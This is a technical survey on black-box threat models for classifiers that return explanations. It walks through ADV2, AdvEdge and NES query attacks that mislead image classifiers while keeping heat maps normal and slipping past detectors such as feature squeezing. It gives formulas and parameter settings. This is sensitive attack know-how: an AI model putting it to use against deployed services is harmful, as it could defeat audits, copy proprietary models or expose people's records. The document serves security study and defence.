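# Black-box threat models for classifiers that return explanations

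## What the service returns and how an attacker's access is described

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "dog" or "wolf" for a photograph, or "approve" or "reject" for a loan application. Most classifiers in use today learned their rule from data, and the rule involves so much arithmetic that nobody can tell from it why a particular input got a particular answer. The field of explainable machine learning develops methods that try to explain predictions, for example with a heat map over the photograph or a list of the entries that counted against the applicant. Some companies sell prediction services that return an explanation on request. Developers use explanations to find faults, auditors use them to look for bias, and applicants use them to learn what they would have to change to get a different decision.

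The same explanations can help somebody who wants to fool the classifier, copy it, or learn about the people in its data. Security researchers have studied attacks on learned classifiers since 2004, when the first papers on tricking spam filters appeared, according to *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017). Attacks are usually divided into "white-box" attacks, in which the attacker can look inside the model, and "black-box" attacks, in which the attacker cannot. The term "black-box" is too broad for services that return explanations, because it covers outputs that let an attacker do very different things. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 25 studies (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), found that the term may describe a service that returns only a label, a prediction with a counterfactual, or the full gradient of the model.

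### The classifier and the interpreter

The classifier f takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and returns a score for every class. The class with the highest score is normally the label. The interpreter g takes both the classifier and the input and returns g(f, x), an explanation of f's output for x. Baniecki and Biecek (2023) also use f and g this way in *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*.

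A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, because each of its 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. For such a photograph, f might return 0.91 for "dog", 0.06 for "wolf" and the remainder for the other classes. The interpreter returns an explanation map, a grid with one importance value for each pixel, which the user sees as a heat map with the bright areas on the dog's head. The map has a third as many numbers as the photograph because interpreters can merge a pixel's three colour values by averaging them or taking the largest, as Noppel and Wressnegger's survey *SoK* describes.

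In the tabular case, the input is a row of named features, such as a patient's record with nine diagnoses and no earlier inpatient stays. For this record, the classifier returns a score of 0.31 for class 1, and the interpreter returns a signed number for each feature. The number of diagnoses raised the score and gets about +0.053, while the number of inpatient stays lowered it and gets about −0.049.

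Noppel and Wressnegger separate "white box explanations", which draw on the model's parameters, from "black box explanations", which use only its inputs and outputs. These terms describe what the interpreter needs from the model, not what the attacker can see. A company can run a white-box interpreter on its own model and return the explanation to a caller who knows none of the parameters. And anyone who can send inputs to f and read its scores can run a black-box interpreter themselves, whether or not the company offers explanations.

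### What an explanation contains

The input gradient, ∇ₓf(x), is the simplest explanation to define. It is the vector of derivatives of the class score with respect to each input value, so each entry measures how fast the score rises when that value increases slightly. The sign carries much of the information. A caller who receives the signed gradient of the "dog" score for all 150,528 colour values in a photograph knows whether to raise or lower each one to reduce the score. For simple models, the gradient also reveals the parameters. Many displays show only absolute values, which show where the model is sensitive but not which way to change the input. Merging the colour channels removes more information.

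A class activation map is coarser. Grad-CAM, the best-known method of this type for image networks, takes the grids of activations from a late layer, weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to it, adds the grids up and sets negative values to zero. For a 224-pixel photograph, the result is often a 7 by 7 grid, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The enlarged heat map may therefore hold only 49 independent numbers. It shows which region supported the class, but little about any single pixel.

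LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs no gradients. It makes many altered copies of the input, scores them with f, and fits a small linear model to the scores, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The explanation is the list of the linear model's coefficients. On tabular data, LIME commonly cuts a numerical feature into ranges and reports a weight for "age between 37 and 48" rather than for age. *Cutpurse* (2026), a paper on copying tabular models, points out that an attacker can use the edges of these ranges as values to try in the next query.

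SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, with the features as the players. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution to the score over all the orders in which the features could enter. These contributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and a baseline score, so the score can be recovered from the baseline and a complete list of exact SHAP values. Calculating exact values takes a lot of computation. According to Google Cloud's *Feature attributions for classification and regression*, the service returns approximations that can shift considerably with the number of samples taken and may also change if the operator picks another baseline. An attacker calculating backwards from these values is therefore working with noisy data.

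A counterfactual is an input close to the original that f labels differently, and it contains no importance values. If the model rejects a loan application with an income of 41,000, for example, the counterfactual might be the same application with an income of 44,000, which the model would have approved. This gives the applicant practical advice, but it also gives an attacker a complete input on the other side of the decision boundary, the surface in the input space where the label changes. Baniecki and Biecek remark that counterfactuals are closely related to the altered inputs that attackers make to deceive a classifier, but serve a different purpose.

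### A response from a real service

The interface is everything the deployed service returns to a caller: the label, the scores, the explanation, and the precision of each. DataRobot, which hosts predictive models for businesses, documents its interface in detail. According to a May 2026 version of its *Prediction Explanations for deployment (Serverless)*, the caller sends one or more rows of data and sets the parameter maxExplanations to the number of features to explain. The patient record above is the documentation's SHAP example.

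| Field in the response | Value in the example | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| prediction | 0.0 | the label |
| predictionValues | 0.3111782477 (class 1), 0.6888217523 (class 0) | the scores |
| predictionThreshold | 0.5 | the cut-off between the two labels |
| feature | number_diagnoses; number_inpatient | the features explained |
| featureValue | 9; 0 | their values in the submitted record |
| strength | 0.0534648234; −0.0490243586 | their signed contributions |
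| baseValue | 0.3964062631 | the starting score |
| remainingTotal | −0.089668474 | the contributions of all other features, added together |

Because SHAP values are additive, the base value, the two strengths and the remaining total sum to 0.31117825, the score for class 1 to eight decimal places. A caller who asks for two features learns the total contribution of the other features, but not how it divides among them.

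The caller also controls much of what the service discloses. For SHAP explanations, the caller can set maxExplanations to "all". DataRobot explains models with more than two classes only with its other method, XEMP, and for these the caller can name the classes to explain. The response also repeats the submitted value of each feature it lists, which is harmless if the caller is the patient's doctor but less so if a stranger obtains the report.

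XEMP responses look similar, but their strengths have a different meaning. In DataRobot's example, a 62-year-old man from a passenger list, the strengths for sex, age and fare are −0.67, −0.63 and −0.35. They sum to about −1.7, so they cannot be shares of a probability, and adding them up does not reproduce the score. XEMP also returns a rough indicator made of plus and minus signs. In the documentation's table for a model with two features, "++" stands for any positive value between 0.25 and 0.75. DataRobot's XEMP response contains both these signs and the strengths to ten decimals; a service that returned only the signs would disclose far less.

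DataRobot does not explain images through this interface, which limits how far the research on heat maps applies to it. Google Cloud's *Explanation* describes a response with Shapley values for the predicted class or, for models configured that way, a list of nearest neighbours with their distances. Google Cloud deprecated the underlying product, Vertex Explainable AI, in March 2026 and will shut it down on March 16, 2027. It suggests that customers consider the open-source SHAP and LIME libraries instead. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers SageMaker Clarify, which returns SHAP values by feature and class, according to AWS's *Invoke the endpoint*. Clarify stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026, according to AWS's *Clarify availability change*. If more operators build their own explanation endpoints from libraries, each will choose what to disclose, and the large vendors' documentation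 will be a less reliable guide to what attackers encounter in practice.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on change

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually very slightly, so that the classifier f gets it wrong. The attacker replaces x with x′ such that f(x′) ≠ f(x), while a person would still put both in the same class. Without a limit on the alteration, the task is trivial, because the attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a wolf.

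The usual limit for images is ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖x′ − x‖∞ is the L-infinity distance, the largest difference between any two corresponding numbers in the two images. With ε = 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, a red value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may change all 150,528 at once. Papers that rescale colour values from 0 to 1 write the same limit as 8/255, or about 0.031. At this limit, a viewer will normally notice nothing, or at most a faint grain.

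Noppel and Wressnegger list other limits. The L0 norm counts how many numbers differ, regardless of by how much. A mask confines the change to one part of the image, as when an attacker can put a sticker on a road sign but can't alter the street behind it. A universality condition requires the same change to work on many inputs. These limits don't fit tables well, because a change of 8 is enormous for the number of children and negligible for an annual income. Biggio and Roli state a more general condition, that the attacker may choose only from modifications the application allows. Malicious software, for example, must still work after the attacker disguises it, and a loan applicant can misstate an income more easily than a date of birth.

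### What the attacker wants

Some attackers want to change the label but keep the explanation, because a person or program uses the explanation as a check. Noppel and Wressnegger describe the hope that explanations would expose manipulated inputs, for example through a heat map that highlights the sky instead of the dog. An attacker who gets the wrong label with an ordinary-looking map passes that check.

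The reverse goal is to change the explanation while keeping the label. Baniecki and Biecek write this as two conditions, f(x′) ≈ f(x) and g(f, x′) ≠ g(f, x). The first attack of this type also used an L-infinity limit on the change to the input. The recipient gets a false explanation of the classifier's answer, which could matter in an audit that checks whether a model relied on something it should have ignored.

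In model extraction, the attacker copies the model by sending it inputs, collecting the answers and training a second model to agree with the first on new inputs. This harms the owner, whose model was a trade secret. Other attackers want private data. They may try to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training set (membership inference), reconstruct a record (model inversion) or recover one sensitive entry in it (attribute inference).

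Attackers with the first two goals produce an altered input, while those who copy models or infer data obtain information, so they differ in whether they need to see the explanation. To reconstruct a record from its explanation, an attacker must have the explanation. Misleading a reviewer requires the service to compute an explanation for the reviewer, but the attacker may never see it.

Biggio and Roli also distinguish attacks that aim for any wrong label from attacks that aim for a particular one, which are normally harder. The same goes for explanations, which an attacker can either spoil in any way or make resemble a chosen picture.

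### Levels of access

An attacker with white-box access knows the architecture and parameters of the target model (the deployed classifier under attack) and can compute its gradients. Biggio and Roli recommend this setting for worst-case tests because the damage done by an attacker who knows everything is an estimate of the most that others could do. When the explanation is part of the goal, the attacker needs to know g and its settings as well as f.

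An attacker without that knowledge can use a source model, a stand-in for the target that the attacker has full access to. The attacker may have trained it on similar data or downloaded it. The attacker crafts the altered image on the source model, where gradients are available, and then sends it to the target. If the image also fools the target, the attack transfers. Transfer can work without any trial queries to the target, but it depends on how similar the two models are.

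With score-based access, the attacker can send inputs and see class probabilities or logits (the raw scores before conversion into probabilities), but not the model's parameters. The scores are enough to guide trial and error. For example, the attacker can change a few pixels and keep the change if the "dog" score falls from 0.91 to 0.90. With label-only access, the attacker sees only the predicted label and can't tell whether the changes are helping until it flips from "dog" to another class.

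Biggio and Roli use the term "zero-knowledge black-box attacks" whether the classifier returns labels or confidence scores, but they warn against taking the term literally. For example, someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals. Someone attacking a malware detector has to find out what kind of features it examines, because changing anything else won't affect its answers.

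### Seven items in place of one word

Oksuz and colleagues argue that the term "black-box" causes trouble because it merges the question of what the attacker knows about the model (its parameters, architecture, gradients or training data) with the question of what the interface discloses. The answer to one doesn't determine the answer to the other. A service may keep every parameter secret and still return the input gradient for any query, which gives its callers much of what white-box access would. Conversely, a company may put a freely downloadable model behind an interface that returns only labels, but a caller who recognises the model still has white-box access.

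Oksuz and colleagues therefore describe an attack by six components: the goal, model knowledge, the prediction output, explanation acquisition, auxiliary data and knowledge, and the query budget. Their survey covers attacks on privacy and model confidentiality. It leaves out ordinary adversarial examples and attacks that only manipulate an explanation, so their scheme did not need to include how far an attacker may alter an input. That limit matters for those attacks, since one that succeeds at ε = 32 may fail at ε = 8. The case descriptions below add it to their scheme as a seventh component, based on the limits in Noppel and Wressnegger and in Biggio and Roli.

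The right-hand column of the table lists the items for Autolycus, an earlier attack on tabular models, in the setup *Cutpurse* uses for comparison.

| Item | Question | Autolycus in *Cutpurse* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | What does the attacker want to achieve? | A copy that agrees with the target on new inputs |
| 2. Model knowledge | What does the attacker know about the target's insides? | The model family; no parameters, no training data |
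| 3. Prediction output | Does the service return a label, scores or both? | Label and a probability for each class |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | Which explanation does the attacker get, and how? | An explanation for each record the attacker sends |
| 5. Auxiliary data | What else does the attacker hold? | A few seed records to start from |
| 6. Query budget | How many requests may the attacker send, and may later ones depend on earlier answers? | A fixed total Q; new records are variations on earlier ones |
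| 7. Permitted change | What may the attacker alter in the input, and by how much? | No closeness limit; the attacker composes the records |

The query budget is the number of requests the attacker may send to the target. It can understate how much the attacker uses the model, because a single request for a LIME or SHAP explanation can trigger a large number of model evaluations on the server. DataRobot warns its customers that XEMP explanations can take 100 times as long as plain predictions. An attacker who requests 1,000 explanations can therefore cause many more evaluations than one who requests 1,000 labels.

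The items also make it possible to measure how much an explanation helps an attacker. This requires a matched baseline, which is the same attacker with the same budget and data but no explanation. Oksuz and colleagues define the explanation's contribution as the attack's success with it minus the success without it, with everything else held fixed. Many papers also change the attack method when they add the explanation, so the gain they report has more than one possible cause.

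### Five ways to obtain an explanation

Item 4 needs more than a yes or no. Oksuz and colleagues distinguish five paths by which an explanation reaches an attacker.

- P1, target-released: the attacker sends a query and the service returns the explanation for it. This is the situation of any DataRobot customer, and the operator can respond by limiting or blurring what the service returns.
- P2, attacker-derived: the attacker works out an explanation independently, either by running a method such as LIME on the target's predictions or by explaining a source model instead. Switching off the explanation endpoint does not close this path.
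- P3, secondary disclosure: the service made the explanation for somebody else, who shared it or from whom the attacker stole or intercepted it.
- P4, privileged access: the attacker uses quantities that normally only the model's owner can compute, for instance how strongly a single training record influenced the model.
- P5, released global artifact: the owner has published a simplified model that approximates the classifier as a whole. Once it is out, the owner can no longer count or refuse queries to it.

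Attacks on labels or heat maps need a further entry, "none", because the service may show its explanations to an internal reviewer and return only a score to the caller. The attacker then has to change or preserve an explanation they cannot see.

In path P3, the caller, the data subject and the adversary may also be different people. Oksuz and colleagues ask for threat models to name each of them, because papers often use one word for all three. An attacker who queries a service about records they created fills all three roles. If a bank employee submits a customer's application and a thief later copies the explanation from the bank's files, each role belongs to a different person, and the thief may never have queried the service about that customer. A cap on queries would not protect the customer in that case; the bank would have to guard the stored explanation as it guards the application.

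## Full access: fooling the classifier and the interpreter together

An ordinary adversarial example changes the label without controlling the explanation map, which often ends up visibly different from the original photograph's. Researchers therefore hoped that a reviewer would spot the attack, and some built automatic detectors based on the same difference. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested whether an attacker can pass this check with an altered image that gets both a wrong label and a normal-looking map. Their attack, ADV2, assumes white-box access to both the classifier and the interpreter.

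| Item | ADV2 |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | A chosen wrong label together with a chosen explanation map, usually the original photograph's own |
| 2. Model knowledge | Architecture and parameters of both the classifier and the interpreter |
| 3. Prediction output | Nothing needed from the service; the attacker computes the scores on a copy |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | The attacker computes the map on the same copy (closest to path P2) |
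| 5. Auxiliary data | The photograph to alter; no training data |
| 6. Query budget | No trial queries; roughly 1,000 steps of offline calculation per image |
| 7. Permitted change | Every colour value, by up to about 8 on the scale from 0 to 255 |

### The joint objective

Zhang and colleagues write the attacker's task as a minimisation. Given a photograph x, a target class t and a target map m, the attacker looks for the altered image x′ with the smallest value of

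−log f_t(x′) + λ · ‖g(f, x′) − m‖₂², subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε.

The first term is the classification loss, where f_t(x′) is the probability that the classifier assigns to the target class. This loss is about 4.6 when the probability is 0.01 and about 0.01 when it is 0.99. The second term is the explanation loss, the sum of the squared differences between the altered image's map and the target map. The weight λ sets how much an error in the map counts relative to an error in the label. An attacker who wants to pass a reviewer's check uses the original photograph's map, g(f, x), as the target map.

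The attacker finds x′ with projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard white-box method. At each step the attacker calculates how the total loss responds to each colour value, moves every value by a small fixed amount in the direction that lowers the loss, and pulls back any value that exceeds the limit ε. For the ordinary attack, Zhang and colleagues set the step to 1/255 and ε to 0.031, and they list no separate limit for ADV2. They also found it more efficient to run a few hundred steps on the label alone before adding the explanation loss.

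### Differentiating through the interpreter

The attacker needs the gradient of the class score with respect to the image for the classification loss, and anyone with the parameters can compute it. The explanation loss also requires differentiating through the interpreter to find how the map changes when a pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues chose four interpreters that work in different ways, three of which required changes to the basic method.

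GRAD returns the absolute value of the input gradient. This map is already a first derivative of the classifier, so computing the gradient of the explanation loss requires second derivatives. Most image networks use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 everywhere above zero and 0 everywhere below, so the second derivatives are zero almost everywhere and give the attacker hardly any indication of how to change the input.

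Zhang and colleagues got around this by replacing the ReLU's slope with a smooth curve in the attacker's calculations. For a positive input z the curve is z/√(z² + τ), and for a negative one it is 1 + z/√(z² + τ), with τ = 0.0001. At z = 0.05 it gives 0.98 instead of 1, and at z = −0.05 it gives 0.02 instead of 0. These values are close to the true slopes but vary with z, which gives the attacker a gradient to follow. The substitution requires a copy of the network that the attacker can edit, so an attacker who can only send queries can't make it.

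CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, sums the activation grids of the last convolutional layer, weighted by a final linear layer's weights. An attack on CAM needs only first derivatives, so plain PGD works. The same procedure worked against Grad-CAM.

RTS is a separate neural network trained to predict the map in one pass. Running PGD against its output alone often failed, so Zhang and colleagues added a third loss term that compares the RTS encoder's representation of the altered image with that of the target class. Someone attacking a service that uses RTS therefore needs the parameters of a second network.

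MASK searches each image for a small region whose replacement with noise sharply lowers the class score. Because the map comes from a search, the attacker has no fixed formula to differentiate. The attacker instead alternates between updating an estimate of the map MASK would find for the current image and changing the image in anticipation of MASK's next update. Because the estimate drifts, the attacker runs the real MASK every 50 steps and continues from its result.

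### Success rates and map similarity

Zhang and colleagues tested ADV2 on ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with two common classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169. For each classifier, they drew 1,000 photographs that it labelled correctly and assigned each a random wrong class as the target. They ran ordinary PGD on the same task for comparison. In the table, map distance is the average difference per pixel between the altered image's map and the original's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell lists the ResNet result first and the DenseNet result second.

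| Interpreter | ADV2 success rate | Map distance, PGD | Map distance, ADV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAD | 100% / 100% | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.05 |
| CAM | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.31 | 0.05 / 0.04 |
| MASK | 98% / 96% | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.09 / 0.09 |
| RTS | 100% / 100% | 0.22 / 0.26 | 0.01 / 0.02 |

PGD alone succeeded every time, so controlling the map lowered the attacker's success rate by at most four percentage points. The classifiers gave the wrong labels average probabilities of 0.98 or more. The maps improved least for GRAD, where PGD alone had not disturbed them much.

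Zhang and colleagues also measured intersection over union (IoU), the area that both maps highlight divided by the area that at least one highlights. They counted a map as plausible if its IoU with the original map exceeded 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. ADV2's average IoU was above 0.5 for every interpreter and above 0.9 for RTS. For MASK on ResNet it was 0.65, compared with 0.21 for PGD.

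These figures show that the maps are similar, but Zhang and colleagues did not test whether human reviewers would accept them. A reviewer who can see the photograph may also notice that a dog is labeled "banjo", even if the map looks normal. A plausible map is more useful to an attacker when the reviewer can't judge the label by eye, or when a program does the checking.

Medical images are closer to that situation. Zhang and colleagues attacked a classifier that placed second in a 2018 challenge on sorting images of skin lesions into seven diseases. ADV2's average IoU exceeded 0.62 for all four interpreters. For CAM, ADV2's map distance was 0.06, compared with 0.25 for PGD. A general practitioner might well rely on such a map, although the experiment included no doctors.

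Full access can also help against other defences. Feature squeezing is a detection method that simplifies an image, for example by smoothing it, and checks whether the prediction changes. On ResNet, smoothing over 3 by 3 pixels detected 98.6% of the ADV2 images made for MASK and 99.0% of those made for RTS. Zhang and colleagues then added a loss term that keeps the prediction the same after smoothing, and the detection rates fell to 16.5% and 3.4%. The maps stayed about as close to the originals as before. To do this, an attacker needs to know which detector the operator uses.

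The comparison with PGD measures how much harder an attack becomes when it must also control the map. It doesn't measure how much an explanation helps an attacker, because the ADV2 attacker can already compute one.

### Random labels and random maps

The attack can change the prediction while keeping the explanation, even though the explanation is supposed to account for the prediction. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that this works because the classifier and the interpreter are only partly aligned. The explanation describes only some of what the classifier does, which leaves the attacker room to manipulate the prediction and the explanation separately.

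To test this, they chose the target class and the target map independently. In one experiment on ResNet, the target map was a rectangle or circle of random size, angle and position, with the value 1 inside and 0 outside. ADV2 produced the target label in 99% of cases for MASK and in all cases for the other interpreters. The CAM maps ended up at an average distance of 0.04 from the random shape and 0.50 from the original map. GRAD was harder to steer, with distances of 0.10 and 0.16. In another experiment, the target map came from a photograph of a third class, so that the classifier gave the image one label while the interpreter returned a map belonging to another. ADV2 produced the target label in all cases for all four interpreters.

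The results show that an attacker with full access can set the label and the map almost independently. They are weaker evidence that the interpreter misrepresents the classifier. A heat map shows only a location, and a classifier could rely on the dog's head for "wolf" as well as for "dog". The altered pixels might also have made the classifier rely on the random patch, in which case the map would be correct. The attacker also has 150,528 colour values to adjust and, for CAM, perhaps only 49 independent map values to match.

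Noppel and Wressnegger trace the problem to post-hoc explanation itself, in which a separate method is applied to a finished model. The resulting explanation can differ from how the model calculated the label, and an attacker can exploit the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at whether some interpreters tie the map more closely to the label. They considered integrated gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight path from a baseline image to the input. Let uᵢ be the change in the i-th colour value and vᵢ the average gradient for that value along the path from x to x′. For a classifier with two classes, the change in the score is then

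f(x′) − f(x) = Σ uᵢvᵢ ≤ Σ |uᵢvᵢ|.

The right-hand side is the total size of the attributions when the original photograph serves as the baseline, which Zhang and colleagues use as a stand-in for the change in the map. If the attacker raises the target score by 0.9, the absolute values of these attributions must add up to at least 0.9. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be loose. Spread evenly over 150,528 colour values, a total of 0.9 is about 0.000006 each, which would be hard to see next to the much larger values in the bright areas.

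### From one interpreter to another

An attacker may know the classifier but not which interpreter the operator runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore took images crafted against one interpreter on ResNet and used the other interpreters to compute maps of them. Each row of the table gives the distances between one interpreter's maps of the crafted images and its maps of the original photographs.

| Map shown by | PGD (no interpreter) | Crafted against GRAD | Crafted against CAM | Crafted against MASK | Crafted against RTS |
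| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRAD | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| MASK | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| RTS | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

The distances range from 0.01 to 0.09 on the interpreter the attacker targeted. On the others, they are mostly close to the values for PGD, which ignores the interpreter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between interpreters seems low. Images crafted against CAM are a partial exception, with a distance of 0.13 on RTS compared with 0.22 for PGD. The value of 0.74 for MASK images on RTS may be a misprint, since it is far from the other values and Zhang and colleagues do not comment on it.

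Low transfer between interpreters supports the partial-alignment conjecture better than the random targets do. If the classifier still relied on the original region after the attack, every accurate interpreter should show that region. But for the same image and classifier, one interpreter shows a normal map and another shows a disturbed one, so at least one of them is incomplete. Zhang and colleagues suggest that each interpreter captures only one aspect of the network. For instance, GRAD uses only gradients, while MASK compares inputs with predictions and ignores the layers in between.

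An attacker with less access has to guess the interpreter as well as the classifier. An image crafted on a source model must fool the target classifier and also produce the right map in the target's interpreter. The table covers only a change of interpreter on a fixed classifier. It does not show what happens when the interpreter stays the same and the classifier changes, as when an attacker knows that a service uses Grad-CAM but has to work with a different network.

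Attacks transfer poorly between interpreters, so operators could run several interpreters on each image and look for disagreement. Zhang and colleagues point out that interpreters often disagree on harmless images too, and that an attacker who knows which interpreters are used can include all of them in the explanation loss. They also retrained RTS to give ADV2 images maps that differ from those of the original images. ADV2 then no longer produced normal-looking maps on the retrained version, while the maps of unaltered images hardly changed.

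### AdvEdge: changing only the edges

ADV2 may alter every pixel in the photograph. AdvEdge, which Abdukhamidov and colleagues presented in 2021, has the same aims and white-box access but confines the noise to edges, such as the outline of the dog, that overlap with the explanation map. According to *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems* (2023), AdvEdge extracts the photograph's horizontal and vertical edges and uses them to set the location and size of each change. This probably makes the noise harder to notice, because the image already varies sharply at edges.

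AdvEdge differs from ADV2 in only one of the seven items, the permitted change, but its attacker also uses the map to decide which pixels to alter. Researchers have since adapted AdvEdge to attackers with less access. *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks* (2023) presents a version that combines transfer with score queries, and QuScore, a score-based attack, uses AdvEdge to generate its starting points.

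### How realistic full access is

Zhang and colleagues call white-box access "a conservative and realistic assumption". They argue that an attacker can train a substitute for the target classifier from its answers, as earlier research had shown, and then build an interpreter for the substitute, since many interpreters derive directly from the classifier. But an attack with a source model falls under a different threat model, and they left it to later work. Their success rates of 96% to 100% apply to an attacker who has the target itself. An attacker can get it if a company deploys a freely downloadable model or an insider leaks the parameters, but an ordinary customer of a prediction service doesn't have it.

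The attacker also needs the photograph in advance. Noppel's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Adversarial Environments*, distinguishes attackers who create and submit an input from those who intercept somebody else's input on its way to the model. An interceptor may never see the input. Noppel's example is a tampered sensor that adds a fixed pattern to whatever it records. ADV2 does not fit that case because every step of its calculation uses the particular image.

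Noppel thinks explanations that attackers can forge may be dangerous. Operators may accept a good-looking explanation without scrutiny, which would leave the system more vulnerable than one with no explanations. This is plausible, but it depends on how people respond to maps, which the ADV2 experiments did not measure.

Noppel also shows that defences can work against each other. One remedy for unreliable explanations is to make them stable, so that similar images get similar maps, but this would help an attacker such as ADV2's, who wants the map to stay the same while the label changes. Requiring the map to change noticeably whenever the label does would instead help an attacker who wants to spoil both the map and the label. An operator therefore has to decide which attacker to prepare for.

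One defense is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model during training and teaches it to classify the altered images correctly. Noppel found, to his surprise, that training against ordinary label attacks was enough to make Grad-CAM explanations robust. Zhang and colleagues ran their main tests on standard ResNet and DenseNet classifiers, so their success rates may not carry over to an adversarially trained classifier, even for an attacker with full access.

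## Scores without explanations: the standard query attack

An ordinary customer of a prediction service can't run ADV2, because the service keeps its parameters secret. The customer can still estimate gradients by sending slightly altered inputs and recording how the scores change. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) made this practical for large photographs in *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples*. A few months later they replaced that paper with *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), which also covers attackers with more limited access. In both papers, the attacker receives no explanations and doesn't have to fool an interpreter.

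| Item | Main setting in the 2018 paper |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Goal | A chosen wrong label |
| 2. Model knowledge | None: no architecture, parameters or training data |
| 3. Prediction output | The probability of every class |
| 4. Explanation acquisition | None |
| 5. Auxiliary data | The photograph to alter |
| 6. Query budget | Up to 1 million per photograph; later queries depend on earlier answers |
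| 7. Permitted change | Every colour value, by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 13 of 255 levels) |

### How scores replace gradients

An attacker who sees scores can measure each entry of the input gradient. Suppose the "dog" score is 0.9100 for the original photograph and 0.9098 after the attacker raises one colour value by 0.01. The entry for that value is about −0.0002/0.01 = −0.02.

This method is called one-sided finite differences. For a 224-pixel photograph, the attacker needs 150,529 queries, one for each of the 150,528 colour values and one for the unaltered photograph. Two-sided differences, which test each value above and below its starting point, are more accurate but take about twice as many queries. For Inception v3, a common classifier that takes photographs of 299 by 299 pixels, *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry, 2018) gives a one-sided count of 268,204.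 The two-sided count is 536,406.

These 150,529 queries yield one gradient, enough for a single step of projected gradient descent. ADV2 takes roughly 1,000 steps per image, which would require about 150 million queries.

### Sampling in random directions

Ilyas and colleagues instead change all the colour values at once, in a random pattern. Let uᵢ be a list of 150,528 random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let σ be a small step size. The attacker sends the photograph with the pattern added, x + σuᵢ, and with the pattern subtracted, x − σuᵢ. After doing this for n patterns, the attacker calculates

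ĝ = (1/(2nσ)) · Σᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ,

where f stands for the score of the target class and the sum runs from i = 1 to n. The cost is 2n queries, however many pixels the photograph has.

For small σ, the difference in brackets is close to 2σ(∇f · uᵢ), so it measures the slope of the score along the pattern. Patterns that raise the score get positive weights in the sum, and patterns that lower it get negative weights. Because the entries of a pattern are independent, the effects of the other colour values on any one entry of ĝ cancel out on average. With enough patterns, ĝ approaches the true gradient, apart from a small error due to the curvature of f. The method is a form of natural evolution strategies (NES).

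Ilyas and colleagues list σ = 0.001 and a population size of 50. Each gradient estimate therefore takes 50 or 100 queries, depending on whether the population size counts individual images or pairs. The attacker then takes one step of projected gradient descent, using the signs of the entries in ĝ, and repeats the process.

With so few patterns, nearly all of the estimate is noise. The cosine similarity between two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. For ĝ and the true gradient, it is roughly √(n/d) with n patterns and d colour values, so 50 patterns give √(50/150,528) ≈ 0.018. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, the attacker would get the right sign for only about 50.6% of them, compared with 50% by guessing.

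The attack works anyway because it doesn't need many correct signs. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry kept the correct sign for a random 20% of the true gradient's values and set the other signs at random, so that about 60% were right overall. One step with this gradient, at a limit of 0.05, misled the classifier on more than 60% of the photographs. A single estimate from 50 patterns is much less accurate than this gradient, but the attacker takes many steps. The true gradient changes little from one step to the next (the cosine similarity is typically about 0.9), while the noise in the estimates is new each time and partly cancels out.

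*You Only Query Once* (2021), a paper on attacks with very few queries per image, notes that a large σ biases the estimate and a small one can make it unstable. Rounding causes another problem when σ is small. Ordinary image files store whole colour levels, and a σ of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level, so saving the altered photograph as a file would erase about 95% of the changes. Rounding the scores has a similar effect, because a service that returns them to two decimals will often give the same answer for x + σuᵢ and x − σuᵢ. An attacker can use a larger σ, but this increases the bias.

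*Prior Convictions* also proves that NES is close to the best possible estimator for an attacker with no prior knowledge of the gradient. Reducing queries further therefore requires prior knowledge. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry used the facts that successive gradients are similar and that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients. They tested untargeted attacks, which accept any wrong label, with a limit of 10,000 queries. NES failed on 22.2% of the photographs and needed an average of 1,735 queries when it succeeded. Using both facts reduced the failure rate to 4.6% and the average to 1,117 queries.

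An explanation could also serve as prior knowledge if it reveals something about the gradient. In the extreme case, the service returns the signed input gradient, and the attacker doesn't need to estimate it. A later attack, AttaXAI, applies the same estimator to the explanation.

### What each loss of information costs

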